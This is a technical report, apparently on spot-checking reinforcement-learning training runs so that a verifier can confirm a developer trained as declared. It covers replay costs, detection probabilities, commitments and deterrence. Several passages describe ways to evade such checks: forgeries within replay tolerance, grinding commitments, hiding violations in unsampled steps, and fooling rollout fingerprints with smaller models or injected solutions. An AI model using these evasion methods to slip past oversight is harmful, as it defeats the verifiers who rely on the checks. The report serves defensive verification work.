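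The transcript should also record the software that carries commands to the sandbox. An earlier version of the Amazon system could report a failed command as successful if the message containing its exit status arrived in two pieces, so even an honest prover's transcript could contain false responses. The prover should also identify each disk image by a hash of its contents, because an ordinary name can later point to an updated image. The images in one set of tasks were 1.3–8.4 GB each when compressed, so storing 512 of them would take 0.7–4.3 TB, less any parts that they share.

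Machine-learning engineering tasks use the same kind of sandbox but take longer to score. The model writes a program that loads data, trains another model and makes predictions, and the reward depends on how accurate those predictions are on held-out data. Scoring can become slower as the policy improves, because fewer programs crash before they start training. At an average of one minute each, scoring 8,192 rollouts would take 137 machine-hours. If the programs train on GPUs, rounding can change the trained model slightly, so the verifier would have to allow for small differences in the score.

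### Rewards from other models

A learned reward model scores each finished rollout, so it can process the whole rollout in a single prefill pass. If the reward model were as large as the example run's policy, with 100 billion active parameters, and reached 40% utilisation, rescoring all 131 million tokens would take about 18 chip-hours per step. The verifier also needs the reward model's weights, but only one copy if they stay fixed during the run.

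The verifier should compare the scores rather than the advantages calculated from them. If all 16 scores in a group lie between 0.500 and 0.502, a rounding difference of 0.001 can turn a negative advantage into a positive one.

The prover may set aside far more hardware for scoring than the verifier needs. *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a training method that combines several kinds of task and scores the rollouts with the corresponding teacher models. Average activity across the GPUs serving 12 teachers was below 3%, because requests came in bursts and each teacher had its own GPUs. A verifier has all the rollouts from the start, so it could load one teacher at a time and give it full batches.

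A model judge is a language model that writes an assessment, which the system converts into a reward. Chen and colleagues note that judges are slower than simple checkers. If the transcript contains the judge's text and seeds, a verifier with the judge's weights can use a prefill check on the judge as well as on the policy. If another company provided the judge as an online service, the verifier may not have the weights, and the company might have changed or withdrawn the model.

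Using a different judge would be a poor substitute. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on computer-use tasks, in which a model operates software through its screen. With ordinary prompts, the verdicts of judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 matched the true outcomes 68–70% of the time on average. At that accuracy, two honest judges would often reach different verdicts.

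### Screens, websites and people

Computer-use tasks are hard to replay even without a judge. The verifier can reset the virtual machine to its starting snapshot and repeat the recorded clicks, but Wang and colleagues warn that this may not lead to the same final state. The machine can be in different states behind identical screenshots, for example with different contents in a saved file, and inspecting it can change its state. Their evaluation kept only rollouts whose outcome was the same in six repetitions, and it left out tasks from one benchmark that required network access or Google Drive. A developer training a model on computer use might not apply such filters.

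If the prover saved the final state of every machine, the verifier could inspect those states directly. But with 8 GB of memory per machine, a step of 8,192 rollouts would need about 66 TB of storage before compression, more than four times the size of a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. The prover could save only the states from a random sample of rollouts, but the verifier would have to choose the sample during training.

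Neither party controls the environment when it includes live websites. In one web-research task that Xiao and colleagues studied, the model used outside search and document services that limited the number of requests. In the baseline system, a rollout could retry a request up to three times after an error or a 600-second timeout. A verifier repeating the same search a month later could get different results, and it would have to stay within the same request limits.

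If the service has changed, the verifier can still check the model's tokens against the recorded responses, and it can rescore the final answer if the grader is available. But it can't confirm that the service returned the recorded text, that a reported timeout happened, or that the prover didn't repeat a request until it got a response it liked. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't leave proof of its contents that a third party can check later. An archived copy of a page may help with public websites, but not with personalised search results or private services.

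The developer could avoid much of this problem by training on a stored copy of the web, or by sending all requests through a logging server that the verifier controls. Either measure has to be in place before the run. Otherwise, the verifier can only measure what share of rollouts depends on responses that nobody can reproduce, and a rule could limit that share.

Human ratings usually affect the policy through a reward model trained on them. In that case the ratings are a fixed dataset, and the verifier can replay the reward model's training like any other supervised training. The verifier can't reproduce the ratings themselves, but it could ask new raters to judge a sample and check whether they agree with the recorded ratings about as often as the developer's raters agreed with each other. This might expose large-scale falsification, but not a few altered ratings.

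### Measured time and hardware

Most published measurements of environment costs concern coding tasks.

| Quantity | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a sandbox | 17.4 s if the machine must download the image, 4.1 s if it has a copy (medians) | Yan and colleagues |
| Slowest start-up | About an hour, with up to 960 rollouts at once | Chen and colleagues |
| Size of a sandbox | 2 virtual processors, 8 GiB of memory | Yan and colleagues |
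| Time limit for tests | 1,800 s | Yan and colleagues |
| Part of a sandbox's life spent waiting for the model | 74–91% | Yan and colleagues |
| Part of a sandbox's life in active use | 47% on average | Xiao and colleagues |
| Share of the trainer's step time due to running tests | 8–11% with one test suite, 38% with two | Yan and colleagues |
| Cost of sandboxes relative to GPUs | 1.7–4.0% | Yan and colleagues |

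The hour-long start-up came from limits on Chen and colleagues' account with a sandbox provider. A verifier is less likely to face such delays because it doesn't need to start thousands of sandboxes at once. Even in the team's coding runs, model inference took most of the rollout time. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports much faster preparation without containers, the usual way of isolating a sandbox. However, a verifier that changed the isolation method might also change some test results.

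Based on the waiting figures, a replay would probably need much less sandbox time than the original rollout, because the verifier can send the recorded commands one after another without waiting for a model to write them. If everything else took as long as before, a sandbox that spent 74–91% of its lifetime waiting would be needed for only 9–26% of the original time. In the system that Xiao and colleagues measured, it would be needed for about half the original time.

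The verifier can't save much by making the sandboxes smaller, because a lower limit could change the result of a demanding test. This is true even though the sandboxes in one of Yan and colleagues' samples used, on average, only 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9% of their reserved memory. *VenusRL* (2026) identifies memory as the main limit on how many sandboxes fit on a machine in production. One type of machine at Amazon had enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21.

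### An agentic version of the example step

Suppose the example run trained on software tasks and spent 50% of the step's chip time on generation, 30% on environments and rewards, and 20% on the update. The 30% is at the high end of what the measurements suggest. It is far above the cost of running one test suite at Amazon, but below the cost of running two.

With a prefill check that is four times as fast as generation, replay takes

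0.50/4 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.625

of the original step. This is more than the 0.475 for the standard example, because generation is now a smaller part of the step.

If the verifier reruns only a fraction *f* of the environments, the cost falls to 0.325 + 0.30*f*. The last column below assumes that the update still takes 55 chip-hours, so the whole step takes 273.

| Environments rerun | Share of a full replay | Chip-hours per step |
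|---|---|---|
| All | 0.625 | 171 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 130 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 109 |
| 10% | 0.355 | 97 |
| None | 0.325 | 89 |

Sampling whole groups makes sense because each rollout's advantage depends on all 16 rewards in its group. A 10% sample would be about 51 of the 512 groups. As with sampled steps, the verifier must choose the groups after the prover has committed to the record.

When the verifier can rescore a patch without repeating the earlier commands, it could rescore every rollout and repeat those commands only for a sample. If final scoring accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points, rescoring every rollout and repeating the earlier commands for 10% of them takes 0.125 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.445 of a full replay.

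These calculations count environment time as AI-chip time, as if the chips sat idle while the commands ran. The prover's chips may have to sit idle, since the model has to wait for each response. The verifier already has the responses, so it can run the prefill check and the update on AI chips while ordinary processors rerun the environments separately. Its AI-chip time is then 0.325 of a full replay's, even if it reruns every environment.

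The separate processor bill would be small. If commands and tests take five minutes per rollout, 8,192 rollouts need about 680 sandbox-hours, plus 40 to start the sandboxes if every image has to be downloaded. At the Amazon list prices that Yan and colleagues used, an hour of one B200 chip costs as much as 100–200 sandbox-hours, so the whole job would cost about as much as 4–7 B200-hours. Rerunning only a sample of environments would save little money. It would save more if the environments needed AI chips, as with large model judges or machine-learning engineering tasks that train on GPUs.

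## From sampling rate to probability of detection

How many steps a verifier has to check depends on how small a violation it wants to catch. Suppose the prover broke the rules in a fraction *f* of the run's steps, and that checking a bad step always exposes it. A verifier that picks one step at random gets an honest one with probability 1 − *f*. If it makes *n* independent picks, they are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of detection, meaning that at least one check exposes a violation, is therefore

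*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges its inspections of nuclear material the same way. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item if someone has diverted a set amount of material.

If a fraction *f* of training steps contain violations, the number of randomly chosen steps that must be checked to catch at least one violation with probability *P* is *n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up. For a 95% chance of detection, *n* is roughly 3/*f* when *f* is small, so if 1% of steps contain violations, 299 checks are needed.

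The formula allows the verifier to pick the same step twice, which would waste a check. A real verifier would sample without replacement, so each honest step it draws leaves fewer honest steps to draw next. If the run has *N* steps and *d* = *fN* of them are bad, the exact probability is

*P* = 1 − (*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

with one fraction for each check. In the example run, *N* is 1,000 and a violation in 1% of steps means *d* = 10. Detection reaches 95% at 258 checks.

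For long runs, the two formulas give almost the same answer. For inspections of plant shipments, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, from the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, uses the exact (hypergeometric) method for small lots and the simpler binomial or Poisson methods for large ones. The IAEA sets its sample sizes with an approximation to the exact formula, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

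### Why short runs need a larger share of checks

The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% detection in the example run and in a pretraining run of a million steps.

| Share of steps in violation | Checks in a million-step run | Checks in the 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 (0.003% of steps) | 29 (2.9%) |
| 5% | 59 (0.006%) | 57 (5.7%) |
| 1% | 299 (0.03%) | 258 (25.8%) |
| 0.1% | 2,990 (0.3%) | 950 (95%) |

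Except in the last row, the number of checks is similar for the two runs, although one run is a thousand times as long as the other. The checks make up a much larger share of the reinforcement-learning run. It does its computing in a few large steps, so 258 checks amount to more than a quarter of the run.

The same pattern holds in remote storage, where customers want to know whether a company still has their files. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupt, checking 460 at random gives a better than 99% chance of detecting the corruption. About the same number of checks is enough for a larger file with 1% of its blocks corrupt.

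A 1% sample is therefore much better at catching rare violations in the million-step run than in the example run. In the million-step run, it gives 10,000 checks, which have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation if about 300 steps, or 0.03% of the run, contain violations. In the example run, it gives ten checks, which have a 9.6% chance if 1% of steps contain violations and a 65% chance if 10% do. The chance reaches 95% only when about a quarter of the steps contain violations.

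This comparison holds the share of bad steps constant, which makes the longer run easier to check, because 1% of a million steps is 10,000 steps, while 1% of the example run is ten. If the violation is ten steps long in both cases, the verifier has to sample about 26% of either run. In Shavit's estimates for inspecting AI chips, the required sample also grows in proportion to the total, because a forbidden training run of a given size needs the same number of chips however large the stock is. To catch a run the size of GPT-3 with 90% probability, inspectors would have to sample about 24,300 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or 2.43 million from a stock of 10 million.

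The share of steps matters more if the rule limits the proportion of training that uses a certain method, while the number of steps matters more if a short burst of forbidden training could do real harm. Ten steps of the example run contain 81,920 rollouts and 1.3 billion generated tokens, which a verifier may not want to ignore.

Very small violations will escape any practical sample. Choi and colleagues expect checking a few random segments to be enough when a prover spreads undeclared data over much of a run, but say their defences would miss a modest amount added to only a few segments. For stored files, Ateniese and colleagues add redundant data so that the customer can repair any corruption too small for the spot checks to detect. Nothing comparable exists for training. Missing small violations may not matter much for a limit on total computing, since Shavit points out that a violation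 of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences. It matters more for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a developer might need very little data to insert one.

### Sampling rollouts within steps

The verifier can't add steps to a finished run, but it doesn't have to check all 8,192 rollouts in each step it samples from the example run. If the prover faked every rollout in a bad step, checking any one of them would expose it. Checking one rollout from each of 258 random steps would then give the same 95% chance of detection as checking all 2.1 million rollouts in those steps.

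A more careful prover would fake only some of the rollouts in a step. Let *a* be the fraction of bad rollouts in a bad step. The verifier samples *m* steps and checks *r* rollouts in each.

1. In a bad step, all *r* rollouts are honest with probability (1 − *a*)<sup>*r*</sup>, so the verifier finds a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*r*</sup>.
2. Only a fraction *f* of steps are bad, so a randomly chosen step leads to detection with probability *f*(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*r*</sup>).
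3. The verifier misses the violation only if this fails to happen in all *m* steps.

The probability of detection is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*r*</sup>))<sup>*m*</sup>

Like the simple formula for steps, this one assumes sampling with replacement, so it is approximate. For a sample of 258 steps, with 1% of all steps bad and every rollout in them bad, it gives a 92.5% probability of detection instead of the exact 95%. The next table corrects for the finite number of steps. It assumes that 1% of steps are bad and that 1% of the rollouts in each bad step are bad, or about 820 of 8.2 million rollouts.

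| Steps sampled | Rollouts checked per step | Total rollouts checked | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 | 8 | 2,064 | 18% |
| 258 | 50 | 12,900 | 66% |
| 258 | 100 | 25,800 | 83% |
| 258 | 300 | 77,400 | 94% |
| 258 | 8,192 | 2.1 million | 95% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 95% |

Checking all 8,192 rollouts per step instead of 300 raises the probability of detection by only one percentage point. At 300, the verifier is already almost certain to recognise any bad step in its sample, and the main risk is that the sample contains no bad steps.

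The plan in the last row avoids that risk by taking a few rollouts from every step. It matches the detection rate of the 258-step plans with fewer than half as many rollouts as the 300-per-step version, and it checks only 0.4% of the rollouts in the run. The verifier has to load 1,000 versions of the policy. That seems practical with files that store only the changed weights, which were estimated earlier at about 15 GB per step for a trillion-parameter model.

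Bad rollouts may also come in clusters. A prover that slipped a forbidden task into a step would normally generate a whole group of 16 rollouts for it. If 1% of the groups in a step are bad, checking 30 rollouts from 30 different groups has a 26% chance of finding a bad one, while checking all 32 rollouts in two groups has a 2% chance. For the same reason, the plant-inspection standard has a separate method for pests that cluster within a shipment. A verifier should therefore spread its sample over as many groups as possible. It can rescore one rollout from a group and compare the result with the recorded reward. It can then calculate the advantages of all 16 rollouts from their recorded rewards, which takes almost no computing.

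### The update still needs whole steps

Checking rollouts doesn't test the update. Even if every rollout and reward in a step is genuine, the prover could have added undeclared examples to the gradient, changed the loss function or trained further before saving the next checkpoint. To detect this, the verifier must replay the update and compare the resulting weights, which requires every rollout that contributed to the gradient.

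To catch violations of this kind, the verifier must again sample whole steps. It needs to sample 258 steps for a 95% chance of catching a violation that occurs in 1% of the run's steps, no matter how few rollouts it checks. In the example run, an update takes a quarter of a step's chip time, so replaying the updates from the sampled steps would alone take about 6.5% of the run's chip time.

A developer that makes several updates per step could let the verifier sample individual updates instead of whole steps. With 16 updates per step, as in DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero, the example run would have 16,000 updates. If the prover saved a full checkpoint after each one, the verifier could catch a violation in 1% of them by replaying 296, or 1.9% of the total. But the checkpoints for a trillion-parameter model would take up 224 PB instead of 14 PB. And if the prover confined its violation to one update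 in each of ten steps, the verifier would again need to replay about 26% of the updates.

### Missed violations

The calculations so far assume that a check always exposes a bad step or rollout. In practice it may do so only some of the time. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, a design for rewarding people who train models over a blockchain, call this probability *κ* (kappa). The effective share of bad steps is then *κf*, and the formula becomes

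*P* = 1 − (1 − *κf*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a check detects a bad step half the time, a long run needs 598 checks instead of 299. The example run needs checks on just over half its steps instead of about a quarter.

Shavit's formula for chip inspections makes the same adjustment. A chip that took part in a forbidden run gives the inspector evidence only if it saved a snapshot of the weights, so the formula multiplies the share of chips involved by the probability that a chip saved one. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has about a 95% chance of saving at least one over 30 days.

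For training checks, *κ* depends on how large the violation is compared with the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences. More checks help if the violation sometimes exceeds this tolerance by chance, but not if it always stays within it, because *κ* is then zero.

A stricter tolerance raises *κ* but makes more honest steps fail. Choi and colleagues make this trade-off explicit by defining a reproducible segment with two settings: the largest error they allow between the replayed and recorded weights, and how often an honest replay may exceed it.

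### False alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms per check adds up over thousands of checks. The table shows how many false alarms a verifier should expect when checking an honest prover.

| False-alarm rate per check | 258 updates | 30,000 rollouts | 77,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 300 | 774 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 30 | 77 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

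If an honest prover has a 1% chance of failing each update check, a verifier that treats any failure as proof of cheating would falsely accuse 92.5% of honest provers over 258 checks. Software tests can also produce honest mismatches when the verifier rescores rewards. The results from Amazon's sandboxes are consistent with an honest mismatch rate as high as 0.14%, which would produce about 108 mismatches in 77,400 rollouts.

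*The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes how IAEA inspectors compare each item's declared and measured values. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they treat it as an alarm and investigate the cause before drawing conclusions. A verifier of training could likewise repeat the failed check with the prover's exact chips and software, or regenerate the rollout in its original batch. This is slow, but 774 rollouts are less than 0.01% of those in the run.

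If a follow-up test also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the original test's, it reduces 774 false alarms to about eight. Another such test would probably leave none. But the errors may not be independent, because a rollout that failed when rounding sent a token to a different expert may fail again for the same reason.

Counting alarms is a poor substitute for investigating them when the violation is small. With 77,400 checks and a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier should expect about 774 false alarms, a number that typically varies by about 28 in either direction. The small violation in the earlier table would add fewer than eight alarms. The 94% chance of detection in that table therefore assumes that the verifier can tell those few alarms apart from hundreds of false ones. Counting works for larger violations. If 1% of all rollouts were bad and the checks exposed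 every one, the number of alarms would roughly double.

Deviations too small to trigger an alarm individually may still show up in an average. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* studies inspections that test items individually and also test the combined differences across a class of items. The equivalent for rollouts would be to average the scores from thousands of prefill checks. A prover that consistently recorded slightly worse tokens might pass every individual test but raise the average above the level expected from an honest prover.

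Having several verifiers check separate random samples also increases the chance of detection, as long as one confirmed failure is enough to reject the record. Requiring a majority makes rejection much less likely. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a prover cheats in one of 1,000 stages of training, and each verifier checks 50 stages, with a one-in-two chance of noticing the cheating if it checks the bad one. Each verifier has a 1 in 40 chance of detecting it. At least one of five verifiers would notice about 12% of the time, but a majority would notice only about 0.015% of the time. Zhao and colleagues still use a majority vote, because otherwise a single dishonest verifier could reject every honest record. They reduce the prover's reward for each vote against it, so a minority of verifiers can still make cheating unprofitable.

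### Committing to the record before the draw

These probabilities depend on the prover not knowing which steps the verifier will choose. If the prover learned which 258 steps would be checked before completing its record, it could make those steps honest and falsify the other 742 without risk of detection. The verifier therefore has to draw the sample after the prover can no longer change the record.

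In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, as in Nguyen and colleagues' design, the prover posts its hashes first. The verifier then uses its own secret randomness to select stages uniformly without replacement.

To sample rollouts within a step, the verifier needs a commitment to each rollout and its reward, as well as to the weights. One Merkle root per step could cover all 8,192 rollouts and their rewards. The prover could then reveal only the selected rollouts and prove that they belong to the committed set.

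Using the commitment itself, such as a hash of the record, to choose which steps to check would be unsafe. With a 95% detection rate, one version of the record in 20 would by chance give a sample that missed every violation. Before committing, the prover could make harmless changes to its record, such as altering a comment in a file, and calculate the new sample each time until it found one of these. This would take about 20 attempts on average, each needing almost no computing. Using a number that neither party can predict or control, and that becomes available only after the commitment, prevents this.

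The verifier also needs a rule for missing data. In the example run, a random sample of 258 steps contains two or three of the ten bad ones on average. If the prover could claim to have lost those checkpoints and offer others instead, it would escape detection. Shavit says that refusing to comply with the verification steps would itself indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. A verifier could allow for genuine losses by requiring the prover to report them before the verifier draws the sample.

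### Why the largest updates are not enough

In the original proof-of-learning protocol, Jia and colleagues checked the largest updates instead of a random sample. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, whereas someone faking a record with less computation would probably have to make some large ones. Errors in the faked weights should also be easier to detect in large updates. In their plain-language account, they said that checking the one or two largest updates per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries they had considered.

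Later work showed that this didn't hold against other forgeries. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, once a prover knows which features count as suspicious, it can design a false record that lacks them and exploits the tolerance for replay errors. The number of checks then no longer gives a detection probability, because the prover can ensure that the violation always falls outside the checks.

Random selection avoids this weakness because the prover can't make a bad step less likely to be chosen. But a forgery that falls within the replay test's tolerance will still pass when its step is sampled. Zhao and colleagues address this by fixing the random seeds and keeping the tolerance very small, which would be harder for a large run on many chips.

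A verifier can still use suspicious features to choose additional checks, as Choi and colleagues do when they use low-compute tests to flag segments for retraining. The verifier can also sample some kinds of step more often, such as steps that trained on autonomous tasks. But a prover that knows the sampling rates will put its violations where the rate is lowest, so the verifier should calculate its guarantee from the lowest rate.

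### When a chance of detection is enough to deter

A verifier may not need a 95% chance of detection if a smaller one would persuade the prover to comply. Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the prover and getting caught costs it *L*. If it keeps the benefit either way, a prover that cares only about its average outcome will comply when

*P* × *L* > *G*

If a prover that gets caught also loses the benefit, for instance because it has to delete the model, the condition becomes *P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *G*. With a penalty ten times as large as the gain, the prover will comply if *P* is above 10% when it keeps the benefit and above 9.1% when it loses it. In the example run, ten random checks have a 9.6% chance of detecting a violation in 1% of steps, which is enough only if the prover loses the benefit. If the penalty only equals the gain, no probability of detection is enough when the prover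 keeps the benefit. When it loses the benefit, *P* has to exceed 50%, which takes 67 checks.

Shavit adopts the idea of a covert adversary, as do Choi and colleagues. It comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which presents protocols for joint computations between parties who might cheat but would not want to be caught. Each protocol has a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In one example, a party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation and the other party opens one at random to check it, so the deterrence factor is 1/2. If the other party opens nine of ten copies, the factor is 9/10. Aumann and Lindell stress that the guarantee doesn't rule out successful cheating.

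The probability that a spot check detects a violation depends on how many training steps are bad. Checking 258 steps of the example run gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps, but only a 25.8% chance of catching a single bad step. The verifier therefore has to choose the smallest violation that the guarantee should cover.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the prover cheats to save computing. A prover that skips a small share of the training saves only that share of the cost, so a similarly small chance of losing its reward is enough to deter it. For example, suppose the reward is twice the cost of training, a prover that is caught also pays a penalty equal to the reward, *κ* is 1/2 and no other provers are competing for the reward. By their theorem, two checks are then enough for a run of any length. Without the penalty, a run of 1,000 stages needs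 31 checks.

They tested the design on small image classifiers, with 1,000 stages and no penalty. When each verifier checked 50 stages, the system caught almost all partial forgeries. Even when each checked only one, honest training gave the prover the highest profit.

These numbers don't apply to a developer that wants to hide what it trained, because it gains from the resulting model and might get most of that gain from a few steps. If ten steps of undeclared training are enough, two checks have about a 2% chance of detecting them, so the penalty would have to be about 50 times the gain to deter it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a prover may benefit from training an incorrect model and suggest adding other methods to detect anomalies.

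The penalty also has to be credible. On a blockchain, the prover can make it credible by putting down a deposit before training begins. But a company can lose no more than it has, and a government may believe that the other parties to a treaty won't punish it. Aumann and Lindell say it would be wrong to assume that parties will do whatever it takes to avoid getting caught. A developer that thinks it is in a race for a decisive military advantage might accept a chance of being caught that would deter an ordinary company.

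Punishment may require convincing someone other than the verifier. *Calling out cheaters* points out that a party that detects cheating in the original covert model can't prove it to a judge, and proposes protocols that also produce a certificate anyone can check. In a training dispute, a signed commitment would prove what the prover declared. But a judge would still have to repeat the replay, with access to confidential weights and data, and decide whether rounding could explain any difference from the declared result.

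False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest prover then faces a probability *A* of being punished too. If a cheating prover keeps its gain even when caught, deterrence requires (*P* − *A*) × *L* > *G*. When *P* is 95% and *A* is 5%, the penalty has to exceed the gain by about 11%. If the verifier punishes every alarm and *A* rises to 90%, the penalty has to be 20 times the gain.

Successful deterrence also gives the verifier less reason to do its work. If every prover is honest, a verifier that reports success without checking gets the same result for less effort, and provers can then cheat safely. Zhao and colleagues, who call this the Verifier's Dilemma, have the prover train some stages with alternative seeds and commit to a list of those stages in advance. Verifiers are paid for each listed stage they find, and they can find them only by replaying stages. In the tests, the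 prover listed 20% of the stages, and verifying an honest run took 6.1% of the training time instead of the expected 5%. The design doesn't protect against a verifier who colludes with the prover. A public inspectorate could use the same approach by secretly adding records with known errors to its inspectors' work.

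## Overheads measured in existing verification systems

Several existing systems do part of what a spot check on reinforcement learning would require, and some have measured overheads. Two check only the rollouts from outside contributors during live reinforcement-learning runs, and trust the party that runs the training. Others check that party by replaying its weight updates, but their designers tested them on fixed datasets.

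### Rollouts from untrusted machines

Generating rollouts requires much less communication between machines than updating a model, so a developer can spread rollout generation over computers it doesn't control. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run at the company Prime Intellect, which trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. Outside contributors generated the rollouts on their own GPUs, and a trusted cluster performed the updates. Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

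Contributors earn rewards for valid rollouts, which gives them a reason to skimp on computing or pick easy problems. Trusted validators test for this in several ways:

- They use a prefill pass to check the contributor's TOPLOC fingerprint for each sampled rollout.
- They look at the probabilities of the recorded tokens. If a small model wrote the text and the declared model only computed the fingerprint, many of these probabilities are close to zero.
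- They check that the rollout reached the length limit or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. Otherwise contributors could save computing by stopping early.
- They recompute which prompts the contributor should have used, from a seed based on its address, the step number and its earlier submissions.
- They check that rewards and advantages fall within set bounds.

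The last test is weak because the contributor's own machine runs the unit tests on the model's code and could report a failed answer as correct without exceeding the bounds.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%, because a CPU built them while the GPU kept generating. The validators checked random subsets of the rollouts and usually finished within a minute. In the experiment with shorter answers, collecting a verified batch took about 22 minutes after the contributors had the new weights, so the checks caused little delay. But the description of the validators doesn't give the share of rollouts they checked or the number of chips they used, so the verification overhead can't be calculated from the checking time.

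Jaghouar and colleagues also say that a verifier can audit rollouts up to 100 times faster than a contributor generates them. This figure appears to compare elapsed times. A chip may take several minutes to generate a rollout, but it generates many others at the same time, so the saving in chip time could be far smaller. The figure therefore isn't a good reason to replace the factor of 4 assumed for the example run.

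They also say that generation used 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, which is hard to reconcile with the FLOP counts given earlier. At 2*N* FLOP per generated token and 6*N* per trained token, contributors would have had to generate 13.5 tokens for every one the trainer used. The system discarded groups whose rewards were all equal, which would explain part of the gap. The figure may also reflect the capacity of the contributors' hardware rather than the operations it performed.

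Prime Intellect planned to focus further training of a later model, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), on agentic tasks. For these tasks, validators checking rollouts from outside parties would also have to check the environments.

### Cheating that fingerprints missed

Templar Research's *grail-v0* divides the work the same way. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems for about 320 updates, with a central trainer and outside contributors who competed to produce the most rollouts. One A100 running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts in each six-minute window, while the most productive contributor submitted over 7,000.

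Its validators recompute the rewards, which closes the gap in INTELLECT-2's checks. They also compare activations at 16 positions in a rollout, using a 4-byte fingerprint for each. Checking only 16 positions keeps the proof small but saves little computation, because the model must process all the earlier tokens to calculate the activations at a late position.

In early deployment, Templar Research found two ways to cheat that the fingerprints missed. One was to generate the text with a smaller model, which INTELLECT-2's validators also test for. The other was to change the first few tokens of an answer to include the solution, which made the answers much shorter because the model no longer had to work the problem out.

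The team responded by testing the distribution of token probabilities, both over the whole rollout and near its start. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this test, so the system bans a contributor only when a significant share of that contributor's sampled rollouts fail. If a fingerprint fails, the system immediately bans the contributor for about two hours. Templar Research acknowledges that it hasn't ruled out some attacks, including those based on speculative decoding.

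Templar Research calls the checks lightweight because validators sample only some contributors and some of their rollouts, but it gives no sampling rate or measured cost. The trainer uses each batch of rollouts while the validators are still checking it, so bad rollouts can influence one window of training before the contributor is banned.

That is acceptable to a developer who mainly wants training to succeed. A regulator has a different problem because the developer is the prover. In both systems, the central trainer selects the rollouts and performs the updates, and no validator checks whether it trained on anything else.

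### Replaying a sample of the updates

OVIG, the gradient-based design by Su and colleagues, checks the trainer, which is an outside provider that a model owner pays to fine-tune a model. The provider might skip work or plant a backdoor, so a committee of five replays sampled intervals of the training.

Verification adds an estimated 14.3% to the computation needed for a million-step training run. The estimate is based on timings from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. In the modeled run, the provider trains only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, and the committee audits 5% of the steps, in 25 intervals of 2,000 steps each. The estimate includes hashing the checkpoints but not the one-time work of setting the tolerance.

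The overhead depends heavily on the length of the intervals:

| Share of the run audited | Intervals of 1 step | Intervals of 100 steps | Intervals of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 721% | 10.0% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 1,547% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 2,580% | 52.6% | 28.4% |

With one-step intervals, the provider has to hash the trained parameters after every step, and the committee has to load and authenticate new checkpoints for every step it replays. This fixed work takes much longer than the training, because a training step in this run takes only about 0.12 seconds, calculated from the published totals. Reinforcement-learning steps are far larger, so loading a checkpoint from fast storage would take about 3% of a step's chip time in the example run, by the earlier estimate.

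With 2,000-step intervals, the overhead is nearly three times the share audited. If all five committee members replayed their 5% at the speed of the original training, the overhead would be at least 25%, so the accounting must treat replay as faster or count some of the members' work only once. A single trusted verifier would need only one replay. Auditing 5% of the intervals also gives limited protection against cheating confined to a few of them. If the provider cheated in five of the 500 intervals, a sample of 25 would include at least one of those five only 23% of the time.

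Su and colleagues also say that deterministic replay, in which both parties must get identical results, adds 4.75 times as much computing as OVIG. This ratio also comes from accounting rather than from timed runs of the two systems. Given OVIG's 14.3% overhead, it implies an overhead of about 68% for deterministic replay under the same assumptions.

Their attack tests are more encouraging for a verifier that can't store every checkpoint. They simulated a provider that knew the tolerance and made the largest change that would still pass. When the verifier compared weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack on Qwen3-4B never succeeded with one-step intervals but always succeeded with 2,000-step intervals. When it compared gradients, the attack failed at every interval length. It is not yet known whether this would hold for the noisier gradients of reinforcement learning.

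### Replaying part of the model

A verifier can also replay only some of a model's layers instead of whole steps. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the provider records the activations and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers, and commits to their hashes. The customer can later choose blocks to replay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that reveals only whether the check passed.

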